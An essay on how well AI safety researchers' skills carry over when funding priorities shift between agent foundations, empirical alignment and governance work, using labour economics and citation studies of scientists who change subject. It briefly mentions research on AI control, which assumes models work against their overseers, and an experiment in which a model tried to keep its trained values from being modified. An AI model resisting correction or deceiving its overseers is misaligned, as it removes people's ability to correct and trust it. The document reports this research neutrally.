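# How Far AI Safety Researchers' Skills Carry Over When Research Priorities Change

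## The research agendas and what it means for skills to transfer

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. The field's priorities have changed several times since the early 2010s, partly because it is young and its researchers disagree about what the danger looks like. Each change leaves some researchers, and sometimes whole organisations, with skills they built for different work. How useful those skills remain depends on what the old and new work require.

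A research agenda is a set of problems and methods that people pursue together because they share a view of what would make AI safe. Each agenda is based on a risk model, an account of how advanced AI would cause harm, which implies what work is worth doing. Risk models can differ sharply even between agendas whose daily work looks similar. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly catalogue of the field, lists assumptions beside some of its entries. For iterative alignment, which means nudging a model's behaviour through further training, one assumption is that a model would find it hard to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. Researchers in the control agenda instead work from the assumption that models are already working against their overseers, and look for ways to get useful work out of them anyway.

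In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, divides a threat model into two parts. A development model explains how powerful AI comes about, and a risk model, in his narrower sense of the term, explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. Shah wants both because a solution that isn't based on a development model may not apply to any real system.

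His slides also show how a change of risk model can make a piece of work irrelevant. Suppose the danger is an AI that maximises a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) and seeks power and resources as a means to a high score. One remedy is to build systems that maximise less hard. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a formal version called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, discards all but the top-scoring fraction *f*, and picks at random from what remains. If the score is wrong by at most *c* on average across the trusted distribution, the quantilizer overestimates its chosen action by at most *c*/*f* in expectation. Keeping the top 1% therefore multiplies the possible average error by no more than 100. A researcher who spent two years on such results would know how to prove things about decision rules and when their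 guarantees fail.

Shah himself favours a different risk model, in which engineers train neural networks on diverse tasks and the networks develop general skills. Then the world changes, through a pandemic for instance, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. The remedies he lists include interpretability (working out what a network has learned from its internals), adversarial training, different choices of training data, and a safe fallback policy for unfamiliar situations. Getting the objective right is on his lists for both dangers, but maximising less hard is only on the list for the utility maximiser. Some of the work on quantilizers still carries over, because the theorem remains true and a safe fallback policy has something in common with a trusted distribution of actions. But most of the remedies on the new list require someone who can train networks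 and analyse their internals.

### Three families of work

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how idealised agents reason, decide and trust their successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, set out the agenda in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. Nobody had a working design to study, so they chose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. According to a 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute later renamed the agenda to distinguish it from another that it was starting alongside.

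One of the problems is determining when an agent can trust a modified version of itself. People often do something similar, as in Demski and Garrabrant's example of a driver who plans a route through a new city but not every step, and leaves the rest to a future self. This kind of trust is hard to make precise. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove the action safe, and is considering a smarter successor that follows the same rule with the same logic. The agent cannot check everything the successor would do, because it would already have to be as smart as the successor. It has to reason in general terms that the successor will prove its actions safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe.

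The trouble is in the middle step. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, concerns systems that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Any such system can prove P itself. With □ standing for "it is provable that", the theorem reads

□(□P → P) → □P.

An agent that accepted the principle "whatever I can prove is true" could prove every statement, including false ones and the claim that any action is safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent that trusts its future self without any reason avoids the contradiction, but it puts off a task forever because it can always do it later.

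Work on the obstacle continues. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face it, and constructs two that avoid it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with probability, where Löb's theorem does not hold. By their definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which picks whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. An agent that chooses its entire policy in one calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation leaves no later self to trust. For an agent that decides one step at a time, they must also assume, in effect, that the agent believes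 its own decisions are good. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try others.

That cycle fairly describes the working day in agent foundations. Researchers define something, prove a result about it, notice that the proof depends on one assumption, weaken that assumption and try again. Their tools are a whiteboard and the literature of logic, probability and decision theory, and their audience is mostly other theorists, with some logicians and philosophers. The work needs very little equipment but does need a patient employer or funder, since Demski and colleagues themselves think such theorems are a long way from yielding practical advice.

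Empirical alignment research uses experiments on trained AI models to test safety methods or hypotheses. It can address nearly the same question in a different form. The summary of an interview with Shah, which the podcast host Wiblin recorded in December 2025, mentions an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model tried to keep its trained values from being modified. The researchers didn't have to define trust for this experiment, but they did have to design the situation, run the model many times and rule out more ordinary explanations. In a different line of work, researchers try to delete dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of virology, from a trained model and then check whether a little retraining brings it back.

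The work involves a lot of coding. *What is it like doing AI safety work* describes one researcher who reads papers in the morning, meets collaborators, attends a weekly lab meeting and programs for a few hours. It also describes Alex Turner, who specialised in whiteboard mathematics before moving to coding, experiment design and management. Researchers use models and the computing power to run and retrain them. Many of the jobs are at AI companies, which have the strongest models. The audience for the research is other machine learning researchers and the engineers who might adopt a method.

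Empirical and theoretical work also have different entry requirements. The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety technical research* says that a strong software engineer could apply for some empirical roles immediately, even without a background in machine learning, while theoretical work calls for a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science. A theorist who switches to empirical work may well compete for jobs with experienced engineers who have never worked on safety.

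AI governance concerns how people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Much of the research draws on law, economics and political science. A researcher might compare a registration scheme with a disclosure rule, write a brief on the difference and then explain it to an official who has twenty minutes. The audience can be very different from an academic one. In 2023, MIRI's chief executive attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. The work depends on contacts and a reputation for reliability among people who will not read the technical papers. Governance researchers usually work at think tanks, universities, advocacy groups and government offices.

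Technical AI governance is technical work that supports policy, such as developing evaluation standards or ways to verify an agreement. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from alignment research because it does not aim to make AI systems safer directly. The field's open problems include verifying where a chip is located, confirming what a computing cluster has been used for, and giving outside researchers access to a model without making it easier to steal. The paper comes with a two-page policy brief, which suggests that its intended readers include policymakers.

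Technical AI governance may suit some technical researchers whose agenda has gone out of favour. Reuel and colleagues match problem areas in the field to readers' backgrounds, listing 24 areas for machine learning theory, 17 for cryptography, 12 for applied machine learning, 11 for hardware engineering and four for mathematics and statistics. These matches reflect their judgement, not a record of who succeeded at what. Still, they suggest that general mathematical ability is less useful for this work than an agent foundations researcher might hope, unless it comes with machine learning theory or cryptography.

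The field has focused on each of these at different times. Theory was prominent from about 2013, when MIRI made agent foundations its focus. Experimental work grew as language models became capable enough to be worth experimenting on. Governance work expanded after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In 2025 and 2026 some funders put new money into theory, so a skill that looked obsolete could be in demand again a few years later.

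### Transfer, for a person and for an institution

Transfer is the share of productivity that a researcher keeps after moving to another agenda. If they produced work worth ten units a year before the move and six after it, transfer is 0.6. These units are hard to define because a theorem and a policy brief have no common measure, so estimates have to rely on a proxy such as citations or on an experienced colleague's opinion.

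Agenda-specific capacity is skill, knowledge, reputation, equipment or organisation that loses most of its value outside one agenda. Knowing which approaches to the Löbian obstacle have failed is a clear example, as is a good reputation among legislative staff for someone who moves to training neural networks. The ability to write clearly carries over to nearly any work, and a habit of checking one's own arguments probably does too. Many skills fall in between. Programming, for example, helps with empirical alignment research and parts of technical governance, but much less with drafting a statute.

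An institution can also stay productive when its agenda changes, but unlike a person, it can do so by replacing its staff. Imagine a nonprofit that lets five mathematicians go and hires five policy analysts. A year later, with the same name, donors, board and office, it may be doing well at governance. An institution can therefore show high transfer even if its former staff show none, and whatever they knew about agent foundations is lost to the field unless another employer takes them on. When MIRI announced its turn towards policy, one commenter worried about this, asking whether staff recruited largely for technical knowledge could pivot to work that might need quite different skills.

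Even if a research group replaces its staff, its legal form can still hinder a campaign. MIRI noted that its charitable tax status somewhat limited its ability to carry out policy programmes, and that it relied on working with differently structured organisations that were freer to engage in advocacy.

For individuals, claims that skills transfer tend to run together three tests, and a researcher can pass one while failing another.

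- **Staying in the field.** Does the person still work on AI safety some years after the move? A list of names and employers is enough to find out. It says little about how good the work is, since a person can stay on in a job that someone else would do better.
- **Matching their own earlier output.** Does the person do as well in the new agenda as in the old one? This measures transfer directly and shows what the move cost. It needs a record from both periods and some way to compare them.
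- **The newcomer comparison.** Does the converted researcher do better than a new hire trained for the new agenda?

The last two can rank researchers differently. If a newcomer reaches seven units of output a year, a researcher who falls from ten units to six is a worse hire than the newcomer, despite keeping 60% of their productivity. A researcher who falls from twenty to ten keeps only 50% but is still a better hire than the newcomer.

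Funders have the most reason to care about the comparison with newcomers, because the same grant could pay for either person. The comparison matters even more when a funder doesn't yet know which risks are real. Part of the case for funding an agenda that may turn out to be wrong is that its researchers could switch later. But if priorities do change, the advantage of having those researchers is only their lead over the newcomers the funder could hire instead, minus the cost of retraining. If they have no lead, the earlier funding paid for research on the old agenda, which may have been worth it, but left the funder no better prepared for the change.

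The comparison also depends on timing, because finding and training newcomers takes time. If the work is urgent, a converted researcher who produces six units from next month may be worth more than a newcomer who will produce seven in two years. A fair comparison would therefore measure both people after the same interval and at the same total cost.

It would also have to account for selection. Researchers who change agenda have usually chosen to, perhaps because they expected to be good at the new work or because the old work was going badly. Newcomers have passed a hiring process designed for the new job. Simply comparing the two groups would mix the effect of earlier experience with the effect of how each group was selected.

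## What economic theory predicts about moving between agendas

Earlier experience is only one of the things that affect how well someone does after a move, and economists have been trying to isolate its effect since the 1960s. They study workers who change employer or occupation, and usually use wages to measure productivity. Wages are a poor measure in a field funded largely by grants, so their estimates don't apply to AI safety, but most of their reasoning does. It leads to fairly definite predictions about which skills remain useful after a move, who should pay for learning them, and when a funder should prefer a specialist.

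### General and specific skills

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) distinguishes general from specific training. General training is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. Specific training raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than anywhere else, and completely specific training is useless elsewhere. Most training is partly general and partly specific.

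An employer in a competitive labour market has no reason to pay for general training, because it raises the wage that rivals would offer and the employer would have to match. Trainees pay instead, by accepting low wages while they learn. With specific training, an employer who paid for it loses that money if the worker quits, and a worker who paid for it loses out if fired. Becker therefore expected them to share the cost, in proportions that depend partly on how likely the worker is to quit or be fired.

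The US military, his example of an employer that did otherwise, paid much of the cost of training pilots and mechanics, then paid them less than civilian employers did. It found recruits easily but had trouble keeping them, and well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. Fighter pilots and missile crews learned skills that civilian employers had little use for.

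In AI safety, agendas take the place of firms. Someone who learns to train neural networks can use the skill in several agendas and in many jobs outside safety, so a funder who pays for that training is roughly in the military's position. Knowing which approaches to the Löbian obstacle have failed is closer to missile training, since few other employers would pay for it. The skills that make a researcher easy to redeploy therefore also make them easy to hire away, and a flexible researcher is only useful after a shift if they are still in the field. With skills specific to one agenda, the problem is getting people to acquire them. A young mathematician has little reason to spend years on agent foundations without some assurance that the funding will last.

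Becker's conclusion about general training is probably too strict. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) shows that an employer who can also provide specific training has an incentive to pay for some general training. A safety organisation that wants people to learn its own methods might therefore have reason to teach them machine learning too.

### When only the mix is specific

It is hard to find skills that are useful at only one firm, apart from things like knowing whom to ask there. Lazear's *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2003) proposes that every skill is general and only the mix is specific to a firm. His example is a small Silicon Valley start-up that sold tax software, where managers needed some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms want each of these skills, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions, so a manager who left would probably have to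 take a job that didn't use some of what they knew.

In his model a worker has amounts *A* and *B* of two skills, and a firm pays λ*A* + (1 − λ)*B*, where λ is the weight it puts on the first skill. A worker who moves from a firm with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂ loses

(λ₁ − λ₂)(*A* − *B*).

The loss from moving depends on how different the jobs are and on how much better the worker is at one skill than the other. Someone equally good at both loses nothing from any move.

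The same arithmetic works with four skills. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which each score is the sum of the skills, each multiplied by its weight.

| | Weight in theory | Weight in empirical work | Theorist | Engineer | Retrained theorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Programming | 0.05 | 0.35 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Experiment | 0.05 | 0.35 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
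| Safety reasoning | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| **Score in theory** | | | 8.95 | 4.45 | 9.30 |
| **Score in empirical work** | | | 4.55 | 6.85 | 7.00 |

The theorist's score falls from 8.95 to 4.55 on moving to empirical work, a transfer of 0.51. The drop comes from mathematics, which contributes 1 point in empirical work compared with 6 in theory. The theorist fails the newcomer comparison, scoring well below the 6.85 of an engineer with little knowledge of safety. Retraining raises the theorist's programming and experiment skills to 6 and the overall score to 7.0, slightly above the engineer's.

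The retrained theorist's lead is fragile, since the engineer could close it by raising safety reasoning from 2 to 2.75. If the engineer improved by seven points in total, as the theorist did, and put them all into safety reasoning, they would score 8.25. The comparison also depends on adding the skills up, which lets a high score in one make up for a low score in another. Multiplying the skills together, with the weights as exponents, penalises low scores more heavily. The theorist then scores 3.7 before retraining and 6.8 after it, against 6.0 for the engineer. Retraining looks considerably better on that assumption, because the engineer's weakness in safety reasoning now reduces the value of their other skills.

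Lazear's workers choose their skills before they know whether they will have to move, so they can hedge. They invest in each skill until the cost of adding a little more equals the skill's expected weight, averaged over the current job and the possible next one. If our theorist sees a 40% chance of having to move to empirical work, the expected weight on mathematics falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the weights on programming and experiment each rise from 0.05 to 0.17. The weight on safety reasoning falls only from 0.3 to 0.26, because both agendas use it.

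Workers who feel sure of staying don't invest in skills for other jobs, so they lose most if they have to leave. In a set of Lazear's simulations where each firm used only one of two skills, raising the chance of staying from 30% to 90% tripled the loss from leaving, from 0.15 to 0.45, while the return to experience that workers kept was about 0.50 throughout. He also found that people lose more when they leave firms that use unusual mixes of skills. Both results suggest that agent foundations researchers would lose a lot by moving, because their mix of skills is unusual and many presumably chose the work out of conviction that it would keep mattering.

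The loss also depends on how many other jobs are available. Lazear modelled a thicker labour market by giving a displaced worker two offers instead of one. Workers in such a market specialise more but still lose less when they move, because they are more likely to find a job that uses a similar mix of skills. In our example, suppose a third agenda, perhaps in learning theory, is hiring, with skill weights of 0.4, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.35. The theorist would score 7.8 there without retraining. A funder can therefore make researchers easier to redeploy by supporting a wider range of agendas.

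### Measuring the distance between jobs

Nobody can observe Lazear's weights directly. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, used what people do at work instead. German surveys asked employees which of 19 tasks they performed, such as repairing, teaching or planning. For each of 64 occupations this gives a list **q** of 19 numbers, the shares of workers who perform each task. The distance between two occupations is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

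distance = 1 − (**q** · **q′**) / (|**q**| |**q′**|).

The distance between two occupations is 0 when they use the same tasks in the same proportions and 1 when they have no tasks in common. Bakers and cooks are close together. The furthest move in the data is between banker and unskilled construction worker, and the average distance is 0.24.

Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 West German workers from 1975 to 2001, restricting the analysis to men. People who changed occupation moved shorter distances than if they had picked occupations at random in proportion to size. Moves also got shorter with experience, especially for graduates. Ten years in the labour market cut the distance of a graduate's move by 0.16, about 70% of a standard deviation. We would expect this pattern if workers build up skills tied to particular tasks and so have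 more to lose from distant moves.

Wages also fit this account. Among graduates who moved to a very similar occupation, a 10% higher wage in the old job was associated with a wage about 3.5% higher in the new one. For the most distant moves, there was almost no link. In an illustrative calculation, Gathmann and Schönberg estimated that a graduate displaced after ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3% of their wage in a near move and 30.1% in a distant one. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the calculation leaves out the loss of a job that suited the person.

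The estimates behind that calculation come from workers whose plants had closed. These workers didn't choose to leave their jobs, which removes part of the selection problem, but they still chose where to go next. In the published version of *How general is human capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) attributed up to 52% of wage growth to task-specific skill.

The same formula puts the invented weights for theory and empirical work 0.58 apart, more than twice the average distance between German occupations. The comparison is loose because weights are not shares of workers. The German categories are also very broad, which is a more serious limitation. The most common switch for graduates was between engineering and chemistry or physics, so an alignment theorist and an alignment experimentalist would probably fall under the same occupation in a survey of this kind. The study is good evidence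 that losses grow with distance, but it can't be used to measure how far apart two research agendas are.

### Why deeper fields hold people longer

The distance between agendas may also grow as fields mature. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, started from the fact that inventors must learn what others already know before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they have to study longer or specialize more narrowly.

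In his model, the cost of an education rises with *b* × *D*, where *b* is the breadth of someone's expertise and *D* is the depth of knowledge in the field. If one field is twice as deep as another and people in both get the same total education, those in the deeper field cover half the breadth. The model predicts that they will get the same total education, because people move into the better-paid fields until expected incomes even out, and at that point the same amount of education is worthwhile in every field. US patent data fit this prediction surprisingly well. In 31 of 36 technology categories, inventors who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35 did so at about 29 on average.

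Specialists find it harder to change subject. Among people who patented alone, the probability of switching field between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade between 1975 and 1993. It was also lower in deeper fields. Jones measured depth by the number of earlier patents in the chain of citations behind a patent. He left out inventors who worked in teams, because a narrow specialist can still change field by joining different colleagues. The average number of inventors per patent also rose, from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by the end of the century.

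Some people doubt that this burden explains why progress has slowed. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests other causes, such as badly designed scientific institutions. That dispute is about economic growth and doesn't affect the data on switching.

Agent foundations is a young agenda, so it probably has little specialized knowledge to learn yet. But the logic and probability theory it builds on are deep fields, and so is machine learning. Jones's model therefore implies that switching between safety agendas is easier now than it will be in twenty years, and that it is easiest between agendas that share foundations.

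### The funder's choice

Suppose a funder can support either a specialist in today's favoured agenda or a flexible researcher, for the same money. The specialist is worth 1 a year while priorities stay as they are and *t* after a shift. The flexible researcher is worth *f* in both cases. If a shift has probability *p*, the specialist's expected value is (1 − *p*) + *pt*, and the specialist is the better choice when

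*t* > (*f* − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

With *p* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.5. A specialist who keeps more than half their value after a shift is therefore more valuable, on average, than someone who is always 80% as good as the specialist was before the shift.

Retraining raises the minimum *t*. If the shift leaves three useful years and the specialist spends one of them retraining, producing nothing, their average output over the three years is 2*t*/3. That has to exceed 0.5, so *t* has to exceed 0.75. The next table keeps *f* at 0.8 and varies the chance of a shift.

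| Chance of a shift | Threshold for *t* | Threshold if retraining takes one year of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.13 |

At a 20% chance of a shift, the specialist is at least as good a choice even if they can do no useful work afterwards. At 60%, with a year of retraining, they would have to keep all of their productivity to be as good a choice. The theorist in the earlier example is almost exactly at the threshold in the 40% row, with a transfer of 0.51 before retraining and 0.78 after it. This comparison assumes that a point of theory before the shift is worth the same as a point of empirical work after it. The result is even more sensitive to *f*. With a 40% chance of a shift, raising *f* from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and lowering *f* to 0.6 reduces the threshold to zero.

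The formula also assumes that the funder has to keep whoever it hired first. But the funder could let the theorist go and hire the engineer, who is worth 0.77 on this scale. If the engineer could start at once, hiring a specialist first and a newcomer later would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.77, or about 0.91, against 0.8 for the flexible researcher. If finding and training the engineer took one of the three years, the total would drop to 0.80, about the same as for the flexible researcher. Flexibility is therefore worth less when good newcomers are quick to find, though this calculation leaves out what happens to the theorist.

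### What the simple model leaves out

The formula's result is the same for the hundredth researcher as for the first, but Jones's model includes a crowding term because people in the same specialty partly duplicate each other's work. If an agenda's output grew with the square root of its number of researchers, for example, the first researcher would add 1 unit of output, the fourth 0.27 and the tenth 0.16.

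If only one agenda is worth funding at any time, this changes little. With the same *p* and *f*, a mixture of specialists and flexible researchers is better than hiring only one type when *t* is between about 0.50 and 0.57. Outside that range, the funder should still hire only one type.

The conclusions change much more if several agendas matter at once. Suppose a funder with 13 posts gives theory a weight of 0.6 and empirical work 0.4. Under the square-root assumption, the best split is nine theorists and four experimentalists. If the weights swap, the best split becomes four theorists and nine experimentalists, so at most five people need to move. The funder can pick the five theorists who are best at programming, so how well the average theorist's skills transfer hardly matters. A funder who is unsure which risks are real will usually be in this position, since uncertainty is a reason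 to support more than one agenda. Such a funder can hire quite narrow specialists, provided that a few of them can move.

Priorities may also change back, and the funder then benefits from the specialist's old expertise. The simple formula omits this benefit. Suppose the old agenda is in demand again for an expected fifth of the time after the shift, and a returning specialist works at 0.9 of their former level. Their average value after the shift is then 0.8*t* + 0.18. Without retraining, this has to exceed 0.5, so the threshold for *t* falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

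How much a returning specialist remembers is mostly guesswork. Gathmann and Schönberg's measure of task experience weights past years by how close the old occupation is to the current one, so old experience counts in full again when someone goes back. Someone with five years in theory who moves to empirical work, at a distance of about 0.6, starts with the equivalent of two years' experience. After three years there they have the equivalent of five, and on returning to theory they have 6.2, more than when they left. But this result follows from how the measure is defined, and Gathmann and Schönberg did not test whether people forget. Jones's argument implies that a returning specialist would have to catch up somewhat, because the frontier moves while they are away.

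Dormant expertise is also useful only if somebody can recover it, and a mathematician who has left for finance may not come back. Because the first few people in an agenda are worth the most, a funder could keep much of this option by supporting a small group while funding is scarce. That looks cheaper than asking every former theorist to stay in practice.

### Building aptitudes or building depth

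Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who helped build Open Philanthropy, argues for flexibility in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. His advice is mainly for people early in their careers. He thinks most people's best guess about where they will be working in ten years is wrong, so they should worry less about reaching a particular job and more about finding an "aptitude", a kind of work they can be very good at. Aptitudes include running organisations, research on hard problems, communication, software engineering and working within a bureaucracy.

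Karnofsky compares two project managers. One wants a management job at an organisation in the effective altruism movement, and the other is just trying to find out whether they are good at management. Twenty years later, those organisations don't need project managers, but an AI company has an unforeseen job that takes many of the same skills. The second manager was therefore right to focus on whether they were good at management. Karnofsky adds that people differ enormously in how good they are at their work, and that these differences usually matter at least as much as anything people could predict about which cause to choose.

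In terms of the funder's formula, he claims that *p* is high over a whole career and that someone with a strong aptitude gives up little by not specialising in a topic. He also responds to Becker's problem of people with general skills getting comfortable elsewhere. He says that being ready to switch is valuable in itself, and that people should prepare for it with savings, contacts in the field and a willingness to take a large pay cut.

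This advice is good for managers but less clearly so for researchers, because Karnofsky's most detailed examples are about management, which is among the most general skills. "Research on hard problems" may be one aptitude or many. Studies of scientists who change subject find a pivot penalty, meaning that their work has less impact the further they move from what they did before. This suggests that research skill is at least partly tied to its topic. His point about exceptional people can also support specializing, since becoming exceptional at mathematics usually takes years of concentrating on it.

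The case for deep specialists starts with the problems that only they can solve. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the history that Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world did, Federico Faggin. A field of specialists can still adapt by forming new teams if it has people who can tell which specialists a problem needs and get them to work together.

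Proving a theorem about when an agent can trust its successor may be that sort of problem. A flexible researcher who gets 80% of the way to a proof has not proved the theorem, so *f* for such work could be far below 0.8. If *f* were 0.5, a 40% chance of a shift would not justify choosing the flexible researcher, even if the specialist produced nothing of value after the shift.

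## Studies of scientists who change subject

Citations can distinguish research agendas that the German surveys would group together. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues used citations to measure how far scientists and inventors had moved from their earlier work. The further they had moved, the less impact their new work had on average. This pivot penalty appeared in both papers and patents.

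### Measuring a pivot

Pivot size measures how much the journals cited in a new paper differ from those cited in everything the same author published in the previous three years. It counts how many cited works appeared in each journal, with one list of counts for the new paper and another for the earlier papers. Pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. Gathmann and Schönberg used the same formula for the distance between occupations.

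Suppose there are only three journals. An author's earlier papers cited them 3, 1 and 0 times, and the new paper cites them 0, 1 and 3 times. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1. Each list has length √10, so the cosine is 1/10 and the pivot size is 0.9. If the new paper had no cited journals in common with the earlier ones, the pivot size would be 1. For a paper with several authors, the pivot size is the average of their individual pivot sizes.

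The real data cover about 40,000 journals. To illustrate pivot size, Hill and colleagues describe three people who wrote about Covid-19 in 2020. One had recently studied a related coronavirus in camels and had a pivot size of 0.18. Another had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza and had a pivot size of 0.51. The third had previously modelled urban crime, wrote about the difficulty of forecasting the epidemic, and had a pivot size of 0.95.

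Pivot size measures a change of literature, which often but not necessarily comes with a change of skills. The crime modeller may have used much of the same mathematics in both subjects, and a software engineer who moved between two safety agendas could have a large pivot size while doing similar work each day.

### The size of the penalty

A paper counts as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The main sample contains 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. In that sample, 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots also received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55% fewer.

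These figures leave out projects that never reached publication. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 and found that nearly all of those with the smallest pivots had become published articles within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest pivots had. If two-thirds of high-pivot projects in general reached publication, the chance of such a project producing a hit would be about 1.5%.

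People who change subject a lot might simply be weaker researchers. To check, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, which removes the effect of any constant differences between people. For papers from 2010, a straight-line fit across all researchers shows the chance of a hit falling from 11.6% at a pivot size of 0 to 3.8% at a pivot size of 1. Within the same person, it falls from 10.3% to 5.0%. Both starting rates are high, probably because the comparison requires at least two papers per person in the same year, which skews the sample towards prolific researchers.

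The within-person coefficient of −0.053 means that the chance of a hit falls by 5.3 percentage points, not 5.3 percent, which is about half of the original chance. If hits were a good proxy for productivity, someone who changed their sources completely would have a transfer of 0.49.

The within-person comparison also has a weakness because it includes every paper a person co-authored. A statistician who helps with one medical paper counts as having pivoted, even if they never meant to leave statistics. Some of the penalty may therefore come from side projects that researchers gave less attention than their main work.

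Few moves are complete. When researchers publish in a broad field that is new to them (the database has 22), their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to 0.7. According to Hill and colleagues, in recent years this increase has been associated with a fall of about two percentage points in the chance of a hit, or 40% of the usual 5%. The within-person line for 2010 implies a much smaller loss for the same move, from about 7.7% to 6.6%, or 14%. The 40% figure is larger partly because it includes differences between people and partly because the penalty has grown.

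The penalty appears across most of science. Larger pivots are associated with lower impact in 93.5% of 153 fields, and the relationship has become more negative over time in 88.2% of them. Jones, who coauthored the study, would expect this if knowledge keeps accumulating.

Patents show a similar pattern. The measure of pivot size for patents uses the technology codes of the earlier patents that an inventor cites. Across 1.72 million US patents from 1980 to 2015, patents from larger pivots were less likely to become highly cited, and this penalty grew over time. High-pivot patents were also worth less to the companies that owned them, judging by how share prices moved on the day of issue. That result is useful because investors have no stake in which patents are cited.

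### Possible explanations

One explanation is that the work is as good as before but reaches the wrong readers. Someone new to a subject has no reputation in it and may not know where to publish. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author in the same journal. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, the penalty for a complete pivot was 4.1 percentage points across papers by the same author, and 3.1 points, about 26% less, when the papers were also in the same journal.

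Most of the penalty remains when papers in the same journal are compared, but we can't use this comparison to measure exactly how much reputation matters, because readers of a journal can still skip an unfamiliar name. The comparison may also hide some differences in quality, since a weaker paper is more likely to end up in a weaker journal, where it is compared with other weak papers.

Another explanation is that newcomers don't know the subject well enough. Earlier research found that high-impact papers tend to cite mostly familiar combinations of journals, along with a few unusual ones. High-pivot papers have the unusual combinations, including some that are new to science as a whole, but relatively few of the familiar ones. This pattern is plausible for someone who brings a new idea to a literature they have only started to read.

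But this seems to explain very little of the penalty. Among papers from 2010 in the middle half of the range for conventionality, a complete pivot was associated with a 10.1 percentage point lower chance of a hit. Controlling for both novelty and conventionality only reduced the difference to 9.8 points. Perhaps pairs of journals are too crude a measure of how well someone knows a subject. Or newcomers may lack something that doesn't show up in references, such as research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and scope projects well without guidance.

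### Scientists pushed out of a subject

Researchers usually choose to change subject, so Hill and colleagues looked for changes with an outside cause. They used retractions, which give people who were building on the withdrawn paper a reason to switch.

The study compared 164,988 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction, excluding the retracted papers' own authors, with a control group of 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. The groups were matched on how much they published. The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change after the retraction from the first group's change over the same period, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out.

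Relative to the control group, the affected researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.025 and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points. Dividing the change in hit rate by the change in pivot size gives the implied fall in hit rate for a complete pivot, which the table compares with the earlier estimates.

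| Comparison | Fall in the chance of a hit for a complete pivot |
|---|---|
| Across researchers, 2005–2010 | 7.5 points |
| Within one researcher | 4.1 points |
| Within one researcher and one journal | 3.1 points |
| After a retraction, cited at least once | 16.4 points |
| After a retraction, cited more than once | 19.1 points |

The retraction estimates are about four times the within-person estimate. Forced moves may really be that much worse, since people who choose to move can pick a subject they expect to be good at and wait until they are ready. If so, a safety researcher whose funder drops their agenda would do worse than the within-person estimate suggests.

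I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, though. The calculation extrapolates from an average move of 0.025 to a move of 1. It also assumes that a retraction affects later papers only by making people pivot, when it could also waste a year of someone's work or make readers suspicious of the whole area.

A smaller test in psychology suggests this assumption can fail badly. In 2015 a large replication project tested 100 psychology papers, and 64 failed to replicate. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed papers. The researchers' pivot size rose by only 0.014, while their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If pivoting caused the whole drop, a complete pivot would lower the hit rate by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but it is also what we would see if failed replications hurt researchers in ways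 unrelated to pivoting.

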